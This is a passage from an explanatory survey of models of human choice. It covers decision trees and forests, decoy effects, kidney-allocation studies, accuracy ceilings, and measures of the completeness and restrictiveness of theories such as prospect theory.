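The rule handles the red bus/blue bus problem well. Suppose a commuter cares equally about being able to leave at any time, which only the car allows, and about not having to park, which both buses allow. Half of the time, the commuter considers departure first and drives. The other half, the commuter considers parking first, eliminates the car and picks a bus at random, so each bus gets a quarter of the choices. But each order of aspects gives a fixed ranking of the options. The rule is therefore a mixture of rankings, so it satisfies regularity and can't produce the decoy effect.

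In a fast-and-frugal tree, at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (Brathwaite, Vij and Walker, 2017) gives an example about whether a commuter considers cycling to work. If it is raining, the answer is no. If it is dry and the ride takes 30 minutes or less, the answer is yes. If it is dry and the ride is longer, the answer depends on whether the route is flat. This tree has three questions and four end points, while a tree that asked everyone all three questions could have eight.

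### How people explain their kidney choices

One way to find out whether people use such rules is to ask them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 American adults in 2024, showed each three pairs of kidney patients and asked them to explain every choice.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise did not count each extra unit of a feature equally. One saw no difference between one dependent and two, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases. After the interviewers told them that people live for five to ten years on dialysis, others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years. One participant came close to stating a semiorder, putting years of life first and dependents second, "but that's only if the first factor is close".

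Some rules were less tidy. One participant tallied the pair from the start, reached three to two, and then added that dependents and years of life counted for more anyway. Another decided that the advantages cancelled out and went by waiting time alone. A third gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were closer on everything else, a shift that a weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent.

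Four participants changed their minds while talking about whether a feature mattered. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but then treated them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. If this happens in a survey, a model fitted to someone's early answers will mispredict the later ones, and the analyst will probably treat the errors as noise.

Twenty people are too few to show how common each rule is, and people may make their reasoning sound neater than it was when they explain it. The interviewers also asked participants to rate five descriptions of how they had decided, including if-then rules, weighted features and going with their gut. Most gave the highest ratings to if-then rules and weighted features. Many thought weights described them best, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. So someone can justify one choice with a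 rule and still believe that they weigh all the features.

### Fitting a tree to choices

A statistician can fit a decision tree to people's choices without asking for their reasons. Trying every possible tree would take far too long, so the usual method is greedy. It finds the single question that best separates the choices, splits the data by the answer, and repeats the search within each part.

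Suppose one person has answered 200 questions about pairs of patients and picked the first patient in half of them. Without any splits, the best forecast is 50% and the log loss is 0.69. The computer compares possible questions:

| Question about the first patient | Picked if yes | Picked if no | Log loss after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains at least 5 more years? | 72 of 80 | 28 of 120 | 0.46 |
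| Has more dependents? | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.65 |

The algorithm chooses the question about years. If it stopped there, the tree would forecast 90% for pairs where the answer is yes and 23% for the rest. Otherwise it searches for the best next question in each group, which may differ between the two. It stops when, for example, a further split would leave fewer than five answers in a group. Some methods then prune the tree by removing branches that are probably fitting noise.

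The result is non-compensatory, meaning that a good feature can't always make up for a bad one. The cycling example shows why. Let $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ equal 1 if it is dry, if the ride takes 30 minutes or less and if the route is flat, and 0 otherwise. The commuter considers cycling when

$$b_1 b_2 + b_1 (1-b_2)\, b_3 = 1$$

Each product is a list of conditions that must all hold, and the products are summed because satisfying any one list is enough. Brathwaite and colleagues call such rules "disjunctions of conjunctions". In the rain, $b_1$ is 0, so the whole expression is 0 however short and flat the ride is, whereas in a logit a short enough ride would outweigh the rain.

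Good predictions don't show whether a person weighs features together or applies simple rules in order, because a weighted sum and a decision tree can each match or approximate the other. If three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each feature outweighs all the later ones combined, so the weighted sum ranks every option exactly as a lexicographic rule would. A tree can approximate a weighted sum with many small splits, but it needs more data.

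### A tree that feeds into a logit

Trees can also be combined with logits, as Brathwaite and colleagues did to model 1,015 commutes by people living in Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. Their tree uses distance, slopes, speed limits, bicycle lanes and the number of children to predict whether a commuter considers cycling and, if so, how much they like it in general. A logit then predicts which of eight ways of travelling the person uses, with the same weights for everybody on features such as travel time.

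Many trees were plausible, so the researchers estimated a probability for each and averaged the forecasts. Their search found more than 5,000 trees. Fitting the logit part took about two hours per tree, so they kept only ten.

Starting from even odds, they calculated that the combined model was over 1,000 times as likely as a plain logit to be the closer of the two to the process behind the data. They decided against testing on held-out data because the sample was small and the fitting slow. The calculation penalises complexity, but the researchers had grouped each feature's values partly by checking how cycling rates varied across the groups in the same data, which gave the tree an advantage.

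The two models' predictions differ most on what would happen if the cities built more bicycle lanes. The logit predicts that cycling's share of commutes keeps rising, approaching the 36% of trips made by bicycle in the Netherlands. The combined model predicts that the share levels off at about the 17% to 19% seen in Davis, a Californian city famous for cycling. In seven of the ten trees, which together had more than 99% of the probability, lanes mattered only for commuters with at most one child.

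The levelling off is more plausible than endless growth, but it partly results from the tree's structure. The tree distinguishes only three levels of bicycle lanes, and the highest starts at 11% of nearby roads. Once everyone is above 11%, adding lanes can't change any forecast. A logit with a curved response to lanes might also have levelled off, but the researchers didn't try one.

### Trees that check which options are on offer

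None of these trees solves the problem of the decoy, because their questions are about features and not about the rest of the list. Chen and Mišić (2019), in *Decision Forest*, use trees that ask only whether particular products are available. Each tree represents a type of customer, and the forest gives each type a share of the population. If type $t$ has share $\lambda_t$, the probability of choosing option $i$ from the set $S$ is

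$$P(i \mid S) = \sum_{t \,:\, t \text{ picks } i \text{ from } S} \lambda_t$$

A customer with a fixed ranking follows a simple decision tree. They look for their favourite product, then their second favourite, and so on, and buy the first one they find. Any random utility model is a mixture of such rankings, so a forest can reproduce it. A forest can also represent choices that random utility models can't, because a customer may find a product and keep checking for others before deciding.

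In the earlier example, adding the decoy D to the list raised A's share from 50% to 60%, which no random utility model could explain. A forest of three types explains it because the third type follows a tree that splits on whether D is available, choosing A if it is and B if it isn't.

| Type of customer | Share | Choice without D | Choice with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 50% | A | A |
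| Always picks B | 40% | B | B |
| Switches | 10% | B | A |
| Total for A | | 50% | 60% |

Chen and Mišić fit a well-known classroom experiment by Dan Ariely in the same way. When 100 students could subscribe to *The Economist* online for \$59 or in print and online for \$125, 32 chose print and online. When print alone was also offered for \$125, 84 did. A forest in which 52% of students switch to print and online when print alone is added reproduces both results exactly.

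We can't tell what percentage of people switch by comparing shares from separate groups of people. In the table, A's share would also rise from 50% to 60% if 30% of people switched from B to A and 20% switched from A to B. The shares show only that the percentage who switch to A is 10 percentage points higher than the percentage who switch away from it.

### What a fully general model costs

Chen and Mišić proved that forests can represent any choice model. With $N$ products, a forest of trees that ask at most $N$ questions in a row can reproduce any choice probabilities exactly. In the proof, a tree that asks about every product has a separate end point for each possible set of products, so it can make any choice in each set. Drawing a choice for each set at random, with the required probabilities, gives one such tree, and a population of trees drawn this way has exactly the right shares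 in every set.

The drawback is that the choice from one set of products then gives no information about the choice from any other. A forest can match all past sales perfectly and still predict that nobody will buy anything from the next set. Chen and Mišić point out that an analyst cannot learn such a model from data without restricting the trees.

The natural restriction is to limit how many questions a customer asks. Chen and Mišić proved that if a shop has offered $M$ different sets, trees with $M$ questions in a row are enough to match all the shares. If the sets were drawn at random, the number of questions usually needs to grow only with the logarithm of $M$, because each well-chosen question roughly halves the number of sets that remain possible. For 10,000 products and 2,000 such sets, trees with 32 questions in a row are enough, except with a probability below one in a hundred billion.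 These results show that fairly simple trees can fit past choices, but not that they can predict choices from new sets.

To fit a forest, the computer starts with a few trees and finds the population shares that best match the data. It then looks for the new tree that would improve the fit most, adds it, and recalculates the shares. Finding the best possible tree at every step can take over six hours in total, even with just eight products and 50 sets. Chen and Mišić therefore grow each new tree greedily, one question at a time. In their tests on real sales, they started from a fitted mixture of rankings, which keeps the forest close to a random utility model unless departing from it fits the data better. The computer can also generate many trees at random and estimate only their shares. Using four times as many trees then halves the guaranteed limit on the extra error.

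They tested the model on two weeks of American shop sales in 30 product categories. The options in each category were the nine best-selling brands and "none of these", which covered all other purchases. The table shows how much each model's log loss exceeded that of a forecaster who knew the actual shares in the test data. These differences are in hundredths, averaged over the categories.

| Model | New purchases from familiar sets | Sets not used for fitting |
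|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 1.72 | 2.09 |
| Latent class logit | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Mixture of rankings | 1.26 | 1.95 |
| Logit with pulls between options | 0.80 | 3.65 |
| Decision forest | 0.60 | 1.32 |

With familiar sets, the forest was best or tied for best in 28 of the 30 categories, all except diapers and photo products. But most categories had only a few dozen sets and often hundreds of thousands of purchases, so a model could do well by memorising the shares in each set. The test on new sets is more informative. In that test, the forest was best in 14 categories and the logit with pulls in eight. The logit with pulls has a high average mostly because of one very poor result on diapers. The medians are much closer than the averages, at 1.53 for the logit with pulls and 1.08 for the forest.

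The trees are harder to interpret. For coffee, the most common type of customer bought Millstone if the shop also had Eight O'Clock, and otherwise bought none of the nine brands. Few people can have chosen this way. The sets of available brands came from different shops, so a brand's presence may only indicate what kind of customers a shop has. The forest also predicts that adding Seattle's Best raises the probability of buying Starbucks by about 25% on average, but shops that stock both may just have more customers who like expensive coffee. Chen and Mišić also counted a brand as available only if someone bought it in that shop that week, so an unpopular brand could be on the shelf but recorded as unavailable.

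A forest identifies options only by name. It can reproduce the semiorder cycle with one tree: if X is available, pick Y if Y is also available and X otherwise; if X is missing, pick Z. Suppose Z would gain 9 years instead of 8. X and Z then differ by only one year, so someone who follows the semiorder and is choosing between the two switches from X to Z, who has more dependents. The forest still predicts X because its input doesn't include years or dependents. This matters little for a shop that sells the same brands every week, but a hospital sees new patients all the time, and a forest can't predict choices among them.

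### Different tastes or different rules

If people follow different rules, a model that assumes everyone uses the same rule may represent this as a difference in tastes. For example, a mixed logit would represent someone who always takes the cheaper route as putting a very large weight on cost. Hess and colleagues tested this with latent class models in which some classes use a different rule.

In Hess and colleagues' clearest example, a small minority accounted for much of the apparent variation in tastes. The data came from 1,676 Danish drivers, who each made eight choices between two routes that differed only in time and cost. About 14% always chose the cheaper route and 6% always chose the faster one. In a mixed logit without special classes, the value people place on an hour of travel time had an estimated standard deviation of 268 kroner. Hess and colleagues then added one class that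 always takes the cheaper route and another that always takes the faster one. These two classes made up about 10% of the population, and the standard deviation among everyone else fell to 126 kroner.

They ran similar tests with elimination by aspects, on choices between rail tickets, and with the random regret model mentioned earlier, on commuters' choices between trips. A common formula for the regret that a person associates with option $i$ is

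$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_k \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta_k (x_{jk} - x_{ik})}\right)$$

and the person tends to choose the option with the least regret. Hess and colleagues used a simpler version that counts only the comparison with the most regretted alternative. The table shows log loss per choice on the fitting data, and the share of people the model assigned to the added rule before and after tastes could vary.

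| Added rule | Logit | Logit with the rule | Mixed logit | Mixed logit with the rule | Share using the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheapest or always fastest | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.548 | 19%, then 10% |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.789 | 0.724 | 0.684 | 0.672 | 29%, then 12% |
| Random regret | 0.924 | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.831 | 39%, then 32% |

Differences in taste can therefore be mistaken for differences in decision rules, and vice versa. Adding rules reduced the apparent differences in taste among the Danish drivers, but allowing tastes to vary reduced the share of people who seemed to follow another rule. Hess and colleagues tried four versions of elimination by aspects, and three disappeared once tastes could vary. For the drivers, the extra rules barely improved the fit of the mixed logit. Only regret kept most of its share and still made a sizeable difference.

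As with mixed logit, some of the improvement over the plain logit comes simply from capturing how alike one person's choices are.

The same approach can model reference points. When Hess and colleagues let commuters differ in how they judged times and fares, the model assigned 41% to a class with no reference point, 24% to one that compared trips with their current trip, 20% to one that used a trip they had called acceptable, and 14% to one that used their ideal trip. The researchers didn't let tastes vary as well in this test, so these shares may also be too high.

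*Utility maximisation vs. regret minimization in health choice behaviour* tried to separate decision rules from tastes by allowing several taste groups within each rule. Its four datasets covered American smokers' hypothetical and actual choices of tobacco products, Canadians' choices about genomic testing, and South African women's choices of HIV prevention. When the model assumed that everyone followed the same rule, maximising utility fit the data better than minimising regret. But when the model allowed different rules and tastes, people appeared to use both rules in similar proportions.

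Choices alone often can't show which explanation is right. A Danish driver who took the cheaper route eight times may follow a strict rule of always taking it, or may not have been offered a large enough saving in time. An experimenter can test this by improving the faster route to see whether the driver ever switches. Someone who refuses to pay one krone to save an hour is probably following a rule.

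## Measuring accuracy and finding its ceiling

Researchers can't use accuracy scores to distinguish a strict rule from a strong taste if both predict the same choices. Where the predictions differ, they can compare the models on held-out data, but which model does better can depend on how they score the predictions and which choices they hold out. Scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how predictable people's choices are.

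### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Suppose a doctor picks patient A over patient B 70% of the time. Three forecasters all name A as the more likely choice, so each is right 70% of the time, but they give A different probabilities.

| Forecast for A | Accuracy | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Percentage accuracy can't tell these forecasts apart, while squared error and log loss both favour the true probability. This holds for any probability. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected squared error is

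$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can reduce only the second term, which is zero when $q = p$, so $p(1-p)$ remains however good the forecast is. Log loss also splits into an irreducible part and a penalty for forecasting the wrong probability.

In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) interprets log loss as the length of a message. Recording 1,000 of the doctor's choices without a model takes 1,000 binary digits. A sender and receiver who share the 70% forecast can use short codes for likely sequences and need about 881 digits. With the 99% forecast they need about 2,003, so an overconfident model can be worse than no model.

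A model is calibrated if people choose an option 70% of the time when it forecasts 70%, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, analysts group similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with the observed share. A calibrated model may still fail to distinguish between participants. In the first kidney pair, 63% of answers favoured patient A, so forecasting 63% for everyone is well calibrated but doesn't identify who will choose A. Log loss penalises this failure as well as poor calibration.

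### What the test holds out

The usual way to test a model is cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. How the analyst divides the data determines what the score measures.

| Held out | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Some answers from each person | How well the model predicts a known person's next choice |
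| All answers from some people | How well it predicts strangers |
| All answers to some questions | How well it predicts choices between new options |
| A whole population or experiment | Transfer |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Mixed logit beat the plain logit on known travellers' trips but lost to it on strangers' trips. The logit with pulls between options predicted shop sales well for familiar sets of products but was on average the worst model for new sets. The extreme case is a lookup table, which forecasts the average past answer to each question. With enough answers, it is almost impossible to beat on familiar questions, but it cannot forecast answers to new ones.

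Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that ordinary cross-validation draws the fitting and test data from the same source. An analyst who fits a model to online volunteers and wants to predict doctors' choices needs to test how well the model transfers from one group to the other. Flexible models can lose their accuracy advantage in such a test.

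### Asking the same question up to 20 times

None of these tests shows how high a score could go. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again.

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study of kidney decisions and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Study One described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, how much they used to drink and their past serious crimes. Study Two used the five features from the opening kidney example. Each study repeated six pairs of patients, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial. Study One showed each repeated pair once per session and Study Two showed it twice, so participants in Study Two could answer the same question 20 times.

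Participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window. There, they took back fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs, so misclicks probably explain little of the inconsistency. The researchers excluded anyone who gave fewer than 300 answers and any session with a failed attention check, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who dropped out, so ordinary surveys may contain more inconsistency than these studies.

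A person's stability on a pair is the share of their answers that match their more frequent answer. The table shows the results of Study Two.

| Years gained by each patient | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | Over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| 25 and 20 | 63% | 85.8% |
| 10 and 20 | 53% | 86.4% |
| 5 and 10 | 72% | 87.9% |

In Study One, stability was 90% to 95% on the three pairs designed to be controversial, but participants largely agreed about two of them. In Study Two, individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

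Haste doesn't seem to be why people changed their answers. Average stability in Study Two was 93% across all answers and 92% among those that took at least nine seconds. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the second controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because stability was 99% for one easy pair whose patients differed on all five features.

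The best-supported explanation is difficulty. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant and calculated the gap between that person's scores for the two patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54), as a random utility model predicts. But the researchers fitted each person's weights partly to the repeated answers, so someone who wavered on a pair for any reason would tend to get similar scores for its two patients. This could account for some of the correlation.

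They also looked for changes in how people decide. They fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, used it to predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients, and counted how often two models agreed. For comparison, they did the same for a simulated person who follows a fixed lexicographic rule. The table shows the average agreement in Study Two for logistic regression (a logit model) and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

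| Models compared | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Models of the simulated rule-follower disagree on about 11% of pairs even though the rule never changes, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine a model precisely. Models of real people disagree more, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants' way of deciding changed from one session to the next. They may be right, but the simulated rule-follower never makes an inconsistent choice, and someone with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce models that disagree more. A fairer comparison would simulate people whose answers are as noisy as the participants'.

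The table also makes people look less consistent across sessions than they are. The comparison between different people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which had much less fitting error than models fitted to a single session. With equal amounts of data, the difference between the top two rows would probably be larger.

### From stability to a ceiling

An accuracy ceiling is the best score any model could reach with the information it is given. If we know a person's usual answer, the best forecast is that answer, so the ceiling is the average stability, about 86% to 88% on the controversial pairs. If we know nothing about the person, the best forecast is the more popular patient, which is right only 53% of the time on the second controversial pair. If a model given no information about the participants scored 70% on that pair, we should suspect that test answers had leaked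 into the fitting data.

The ceiling also depends on the mix of questions. An accuracy of 85% is poor on the easy pairs, where 99% is possible, and close to the limit on the controversial ones. Most pairs in the study appeared only once, so their ceiling is unknown.

Stability overstates consistency because the researchers identify a person's usual answer from the same answers they then score. Someone who answers ten times by tossing a fair coin will give their more frequent answer 6.2 times on average and score about 0.62, although nobody can predict their next answer with better than 50% accuracy. After 20 tosses the average score is still 0.59. The bias is small for people who rarely change their answer, so it probably adds little to the 86% average, but it inflates the scores of the least consistent participants. Analysts can avoid this bias by finding each person's usual answer in some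 sessions and testing it on the others.

Stability is also different from the chance that two answers match. Someone who picks A 86% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability $0.86^2 + 0.14^2$, or 76%. In the study of AI assistants mentioned earlier, raters gave the same verdict after three days in 68% of cases. If all the comparisons were equally hard, this would correspond to a stability of 80%, so the gap between those raters and the kidney participants is smaller than the difference between the two reported percentages.

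### Completeness

Completeness, mentioned earlier for Shubatt and Yang's model, measures improvement over a naive baseline:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose a model predicts known people's choices on the controversial kidney pairs with 77% accuracy, an error of 0.23. Guessing by coin toss gives an error of 0.50, and the best possible error is about 0.14. The model achieves 0.27 of the possible 0.36 reduction in error, so its completeness is about 0.75.

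Completeness can vary greatly with the scoring rule. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and a model always predicts that answer with 99% confidence. Measured by accuracy, its completeness is 1 because no forecast could do better. Under log loss, the baseline scores 0.69, the best forecast 0.40 and the model 0.65, so the model's completeness is only 0.14.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimated the best possible error with lookup tables. They applied the measure to three tasks:

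- **Valuing gambles.** 179 Swiss students stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 50 gambles with two outcomes. The baseline was the gamble's average payout.
- **Playing games.** Each player chose one of three actions, and the payoff depended on what another player chose. The model assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason.
- **Inventing coin tosses.** People made up strings of eight tosses that were supposed to look random, and the task was to predict the last toss from the first seven. The model assumes that people avoid long runs of the same side.

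| Task and model | Baseline error | Model error | Lookup table error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Gambles, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The table uses squared error for gambles and coin tosses and the share of wrong predictions for games. The raw errors would be misleading by themselves. No formula based only on a gamble's prizes and chances could do much better than the seemingly large error of 67.38, because different people value the same gamble differently. For another set of games, the model's error and the lookup table's error were both lower, at 0.44 and 0.34, so completeness was almost the same, at 67%.

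A better formula may improve predictions when a model is far from complete, as with the coin tosses, but improving a nearly complete model's predictions requires new information about the person or the situation.

A lookup table needs many answers to every question. When questions rarely repeat, Liang explains, researchers instead estimate the ceiling from the error of a flexible learned model. That model may miss some patterns, so the true ceiling could be higher than estimated and the simpler model's completeness lower.

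### The equivalent number of observations

Completeness depends on the choice of baseline. In 2007, Ido Erev and three colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need a baseline. It is the number of past answers whose average predicts the next answer as well as the model does.

To calculate it, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of people's answers to a question. The average of $n$ answers differs from the true mean by $\sigma^2/n$ in expected squared error. Using that average to predict one more answer therefore gives a total error of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Since $\sigma^2$ is also the best possible error, setting the total equal to the model's error gives

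$$n = \frac{E_{\text{best}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

For prospect theory, $n$ is 65.58/1.80, or about 36, so its forecast for a gamble is about as accurate as the average of 36 people's valuations. Expected utility's forecast is only as accurate as the average of two people's valuations.

Halving a model's distance from the ceiling doubles $n$, so small mistakes in estimating the ceiling matter. Each entry in the lookup table was the average of about 160 answers, so the table's error is slightly higher than the true minimum. Correcting for this reduces prospect theory's $n$ from 36 to about 30.

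This measure helps researchers decide whether to survey people or use prospect theory. If they can easily ask 50 people about a gamble, the average answer will be more accurate than the theory's prediction. Prospect theory is more useful when there are thousands of possible gambles and nobody has valued most of them.

### Could the model have fitted anything?

Prospect theory might be 95% complete because it describes how people value gambles, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any set of valuations. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, distinguish between these explanations by fitting the model to invented data. Their measure, restrictiveness, takes four steps to calculate:

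1. Draw a random value for every gamble, subject to basic conditions. For prospect theory, each value must lie between the gamble's smallest and largest prize, and a gamble that is better in every respect can't have a lower value.
2. Choose the parameters that bring the model as close as possible to these values, and record the remaining error.
3. Record the baseline's error on the same values.
4. Repeat this many times and divide the model's average error by the baseline's.

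If $f$ is a random set of values and $d$ measures the distance from it, then

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{average of } d(\text{model}, f)}{\text{average of } d(\text{baseline}, f)}$$

A score of 0 means the model can fit any data that meets the conditions, and a score of 1 means it fits random data no better than the baseline.

The measure takes near misses into account, which matters because many models fit few datasets exactly. If two questions can each be answered with any number from 0 to 1, each dataset is a point in a square. A model that requires the second answer to be larger than the first allows half of the square, as does a model that allows only the black squares of a chessboard pattern. The first model scores about 0.30, but the chessboard model scores only 0.02 because every point is in or near a black square, so the model comes close to fitting any dataset.

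Liang reports that prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, meaning that it leaves 28% of the baseline's error on random valuations. On the students' valuations, it leaves 5% of the error that any model could remove. It fits real valuations better than random ones, so it does capture something about how people value gambles. But it would have fit almost any sensible data fairly well, so its 95% completeness is weaker evidence than it first appears.

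For comparison, Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of disappointment aversion, in which outcomes that fall short of a gamble's overall value count for more. It was considerably more restrictive but only 27% complete, because the behavior it rules out includes much of what the students did.

Researchers can also use the two measures to decide which parameters a model needs. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang removed parameters from prospect theory one at a time in an early draft, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). The draft's formula for restrictiveness was slightly different and gave the full theory a score of 0.29 on the 25 gambles without losses.

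| What the analyst can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of the value function, curve and height of the weighting function | 95% | 0.29 |
| Curve and height of the weighting function | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curve of the value function, curve of the weighting function | 84% | 0.43 |
| Curve of the value function (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

The version that adjusts only the weighting function is more complete and more restrictive than the version that adjusts only the curvature of each function. Adding the value function's curvature to the weighting-only version raises completeness by just four points and makes the model much less restrictive. The full theory's restrictiveness was 0.50 on gambles with three outcomes, where a good fit would be more impressive.

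Often one model is more complete and another more restrictive, and the two measures don't say which to prefer. Cueva's answer is to combine fit and flexibility in a single message length:

$$L = -\ln(\text{likelihood of the data at the best fit}) + \ln\sum_{u}(\text{likelihood of } u \text{ at its own best fit})$$

The sum runs over every dataset $u$ that could have occurred, so a model that can fit many of them gets a large penalty. For a single yes-or-no answer, a model that can be adjusted to predict either answer with certainty has a first term of 0, because it fits perfectly, and a penalty of $\ln(1+1)$, or 0.69. A coin toss has a first term of 0.69 and a penalty of $\ln(0.5+0.5)$, or 0. The two models tie, as they should, because being able to fit either answer after seeing it is no better than guessing.

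Testing on held-out data doesn't always correct for a model's flexibility. One of Cueva's simulations generated data from expected utility and compared that model with one of probability weighting, which also had two parameters. Criteria that penalise only the number of parameters chose the right model 48% of the time, cross-validation 68% and message length 99%. On the Swiss gambles, message length ranked simple models of probability weighting above fuller versions of prospect theory, which agrees with the draft's comparison.

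Researchers can't list a language model's parameters or possible predictions in this way, but they can still give it invented data. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) did this with a language model that predicted the value of gambles directly and an AI agent that wrote and ran code to predict it. The two were almost equally complete on real valuations, but the agent was substantially less restrictive. A two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as both and more restrictive than either.

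In a test of demand models for competing products, nested and mixed logit matched simulated market shares better than plain logit did, but their estimates of how demand responds to prices were no more accurate. A shop setting prices should therefore not choose its model by how well it fits market shares.

### New inputs can raise the ceiling

The best possible error depends on which inputs the prediction uses. In the coin-toss task, a lookup table based only on the number of heads in the first seven tosses achieves 59% of the improvement of one based on the whole sequence. Adding other inputs, such as how fast the person typed, might reduce the error further.

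Fudenberg and colleagues raised the ceiling for gambles by adding information about the person. They divided 100 people into three groups based on how they valued five of the gambles. They then used the same five valuations to assign 71 other people to these groups, and predicted how those 71 would value the remaining 45 gambles. The lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Prospect theory, with separate parameters for each group, had an error of 57.14, also below the best possible error without groups. The two tests covered different people and gambles, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

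A ceiling based on repeated questions can also rise. For example, if a participant always favours the patient on the left, a model that knows the patients' positions could predict all of that participant's choices.

### Noise or missed structure?

When a model stops improving, its remaining errors may be noise or may follow a pattern the model can't represent. One way to find out is to fit much more flexible models to the same inputs and see whether the errors shrink. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this for choices between two slot machines with different average payouts.

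Each game began with four plays in which the experimenters chose the machine. Players then had one free choice in short games and six in long games. Exploring is useful in a long game because what players learn can guide their later choices. Luo and colleagues mainly studied the first free choice, when players had the same kind of information in both types of game.

People's first free choices are more variable in long games. The standard model of this task is a logit:

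$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B)/\eta}}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference between the machines' average payouts so far, $\Delta I$ shows which machine the player knows less about, $B$ is a preference for one side, and $\eta$ is the amount of noise. In the model, part of the extra variation in long games comes from a larger $\eta$. But players could instead be following a complicated rule that the formula leaves out. If so, flexible models should predict long games better and reduce the difference from short games.

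The researchers combined data on 169,376 games played by 1,392 people and fitted several kinds of neural network. The table shows accuracy on held-out games, averaged over the networks.

| Data and inputs | Logit, short games | Logit, long games | Networks, short games | Networks, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current game, all people pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Current game and the person's identity | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
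| Each person's first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |

When data from all players were pooled, the networks were no more accurate than a three-parameter formula. This suggests that the formula was close to the highest accuracy possible with those inputs. Adding each player's identity to the models' inputs made the networks more accurate, but the gap of about six points between short and long games remained.

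Accuracy understates what the networks learned about individuals, because much of their advantage over the logit was in better probabilities. When given the player's identity, they were only about two points more accurate than the logit, but their log loss was between 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the logit.

The results for first games are weaker evidence. The gap shrank from 11 points with the logit to about eight with the networks, but only because the networks did worse in short games. The test set also contained only about 140 games, because there was one game per person.

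Luo and colleagues then let some networks carry information over from earlier games. This didn't improve accuracy, which was 78% in short games and 73% in long ones. But the networks could carry over only the four dictated plays and their payouts, not the person's own earlier choices, so they couldn't detect a habit such as repeating the last free choice.

Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer plays remained. This fits the idea that people choose more randomly when exploring is more useful. Even the last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game, but the network's prediction relied on its own forecasts of the earlier free choices, so errors could build up.

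Together with the results for pooled and known players, this makes it unlikely that the simplicity of the usual formula explains all the extra variation. In an earlier experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, people played identical games twice. Some of the variation recurred the second time, so it wasn't all noise, but a substantial part did not.

Neither method can rule out causes that nobody measured. Luo and colleagues give as examples where players were looking, whether they were fidgeting, and how bored or alert they were. They suggest recording eye movements, video and heart rate alongside the choices. If any of these predicted which machine people try in long games, some of the exploration now counted as random would be predictable.

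## Neural networks and hybrids trained on choice data

Luo and colleagues fitted networks to pooled choices between slot machines, and the networks were no more accurate than a three-parameter formula. A network can learn more from choices between gambles whose prizes and chances people can read, because two gambles can differ in many ways at once. But networks trained on small datasets predict these choices less accurately than psychological theories do. Researchers have responded by collecting far more choices or by building a theory into the network.

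### From features to a choice share

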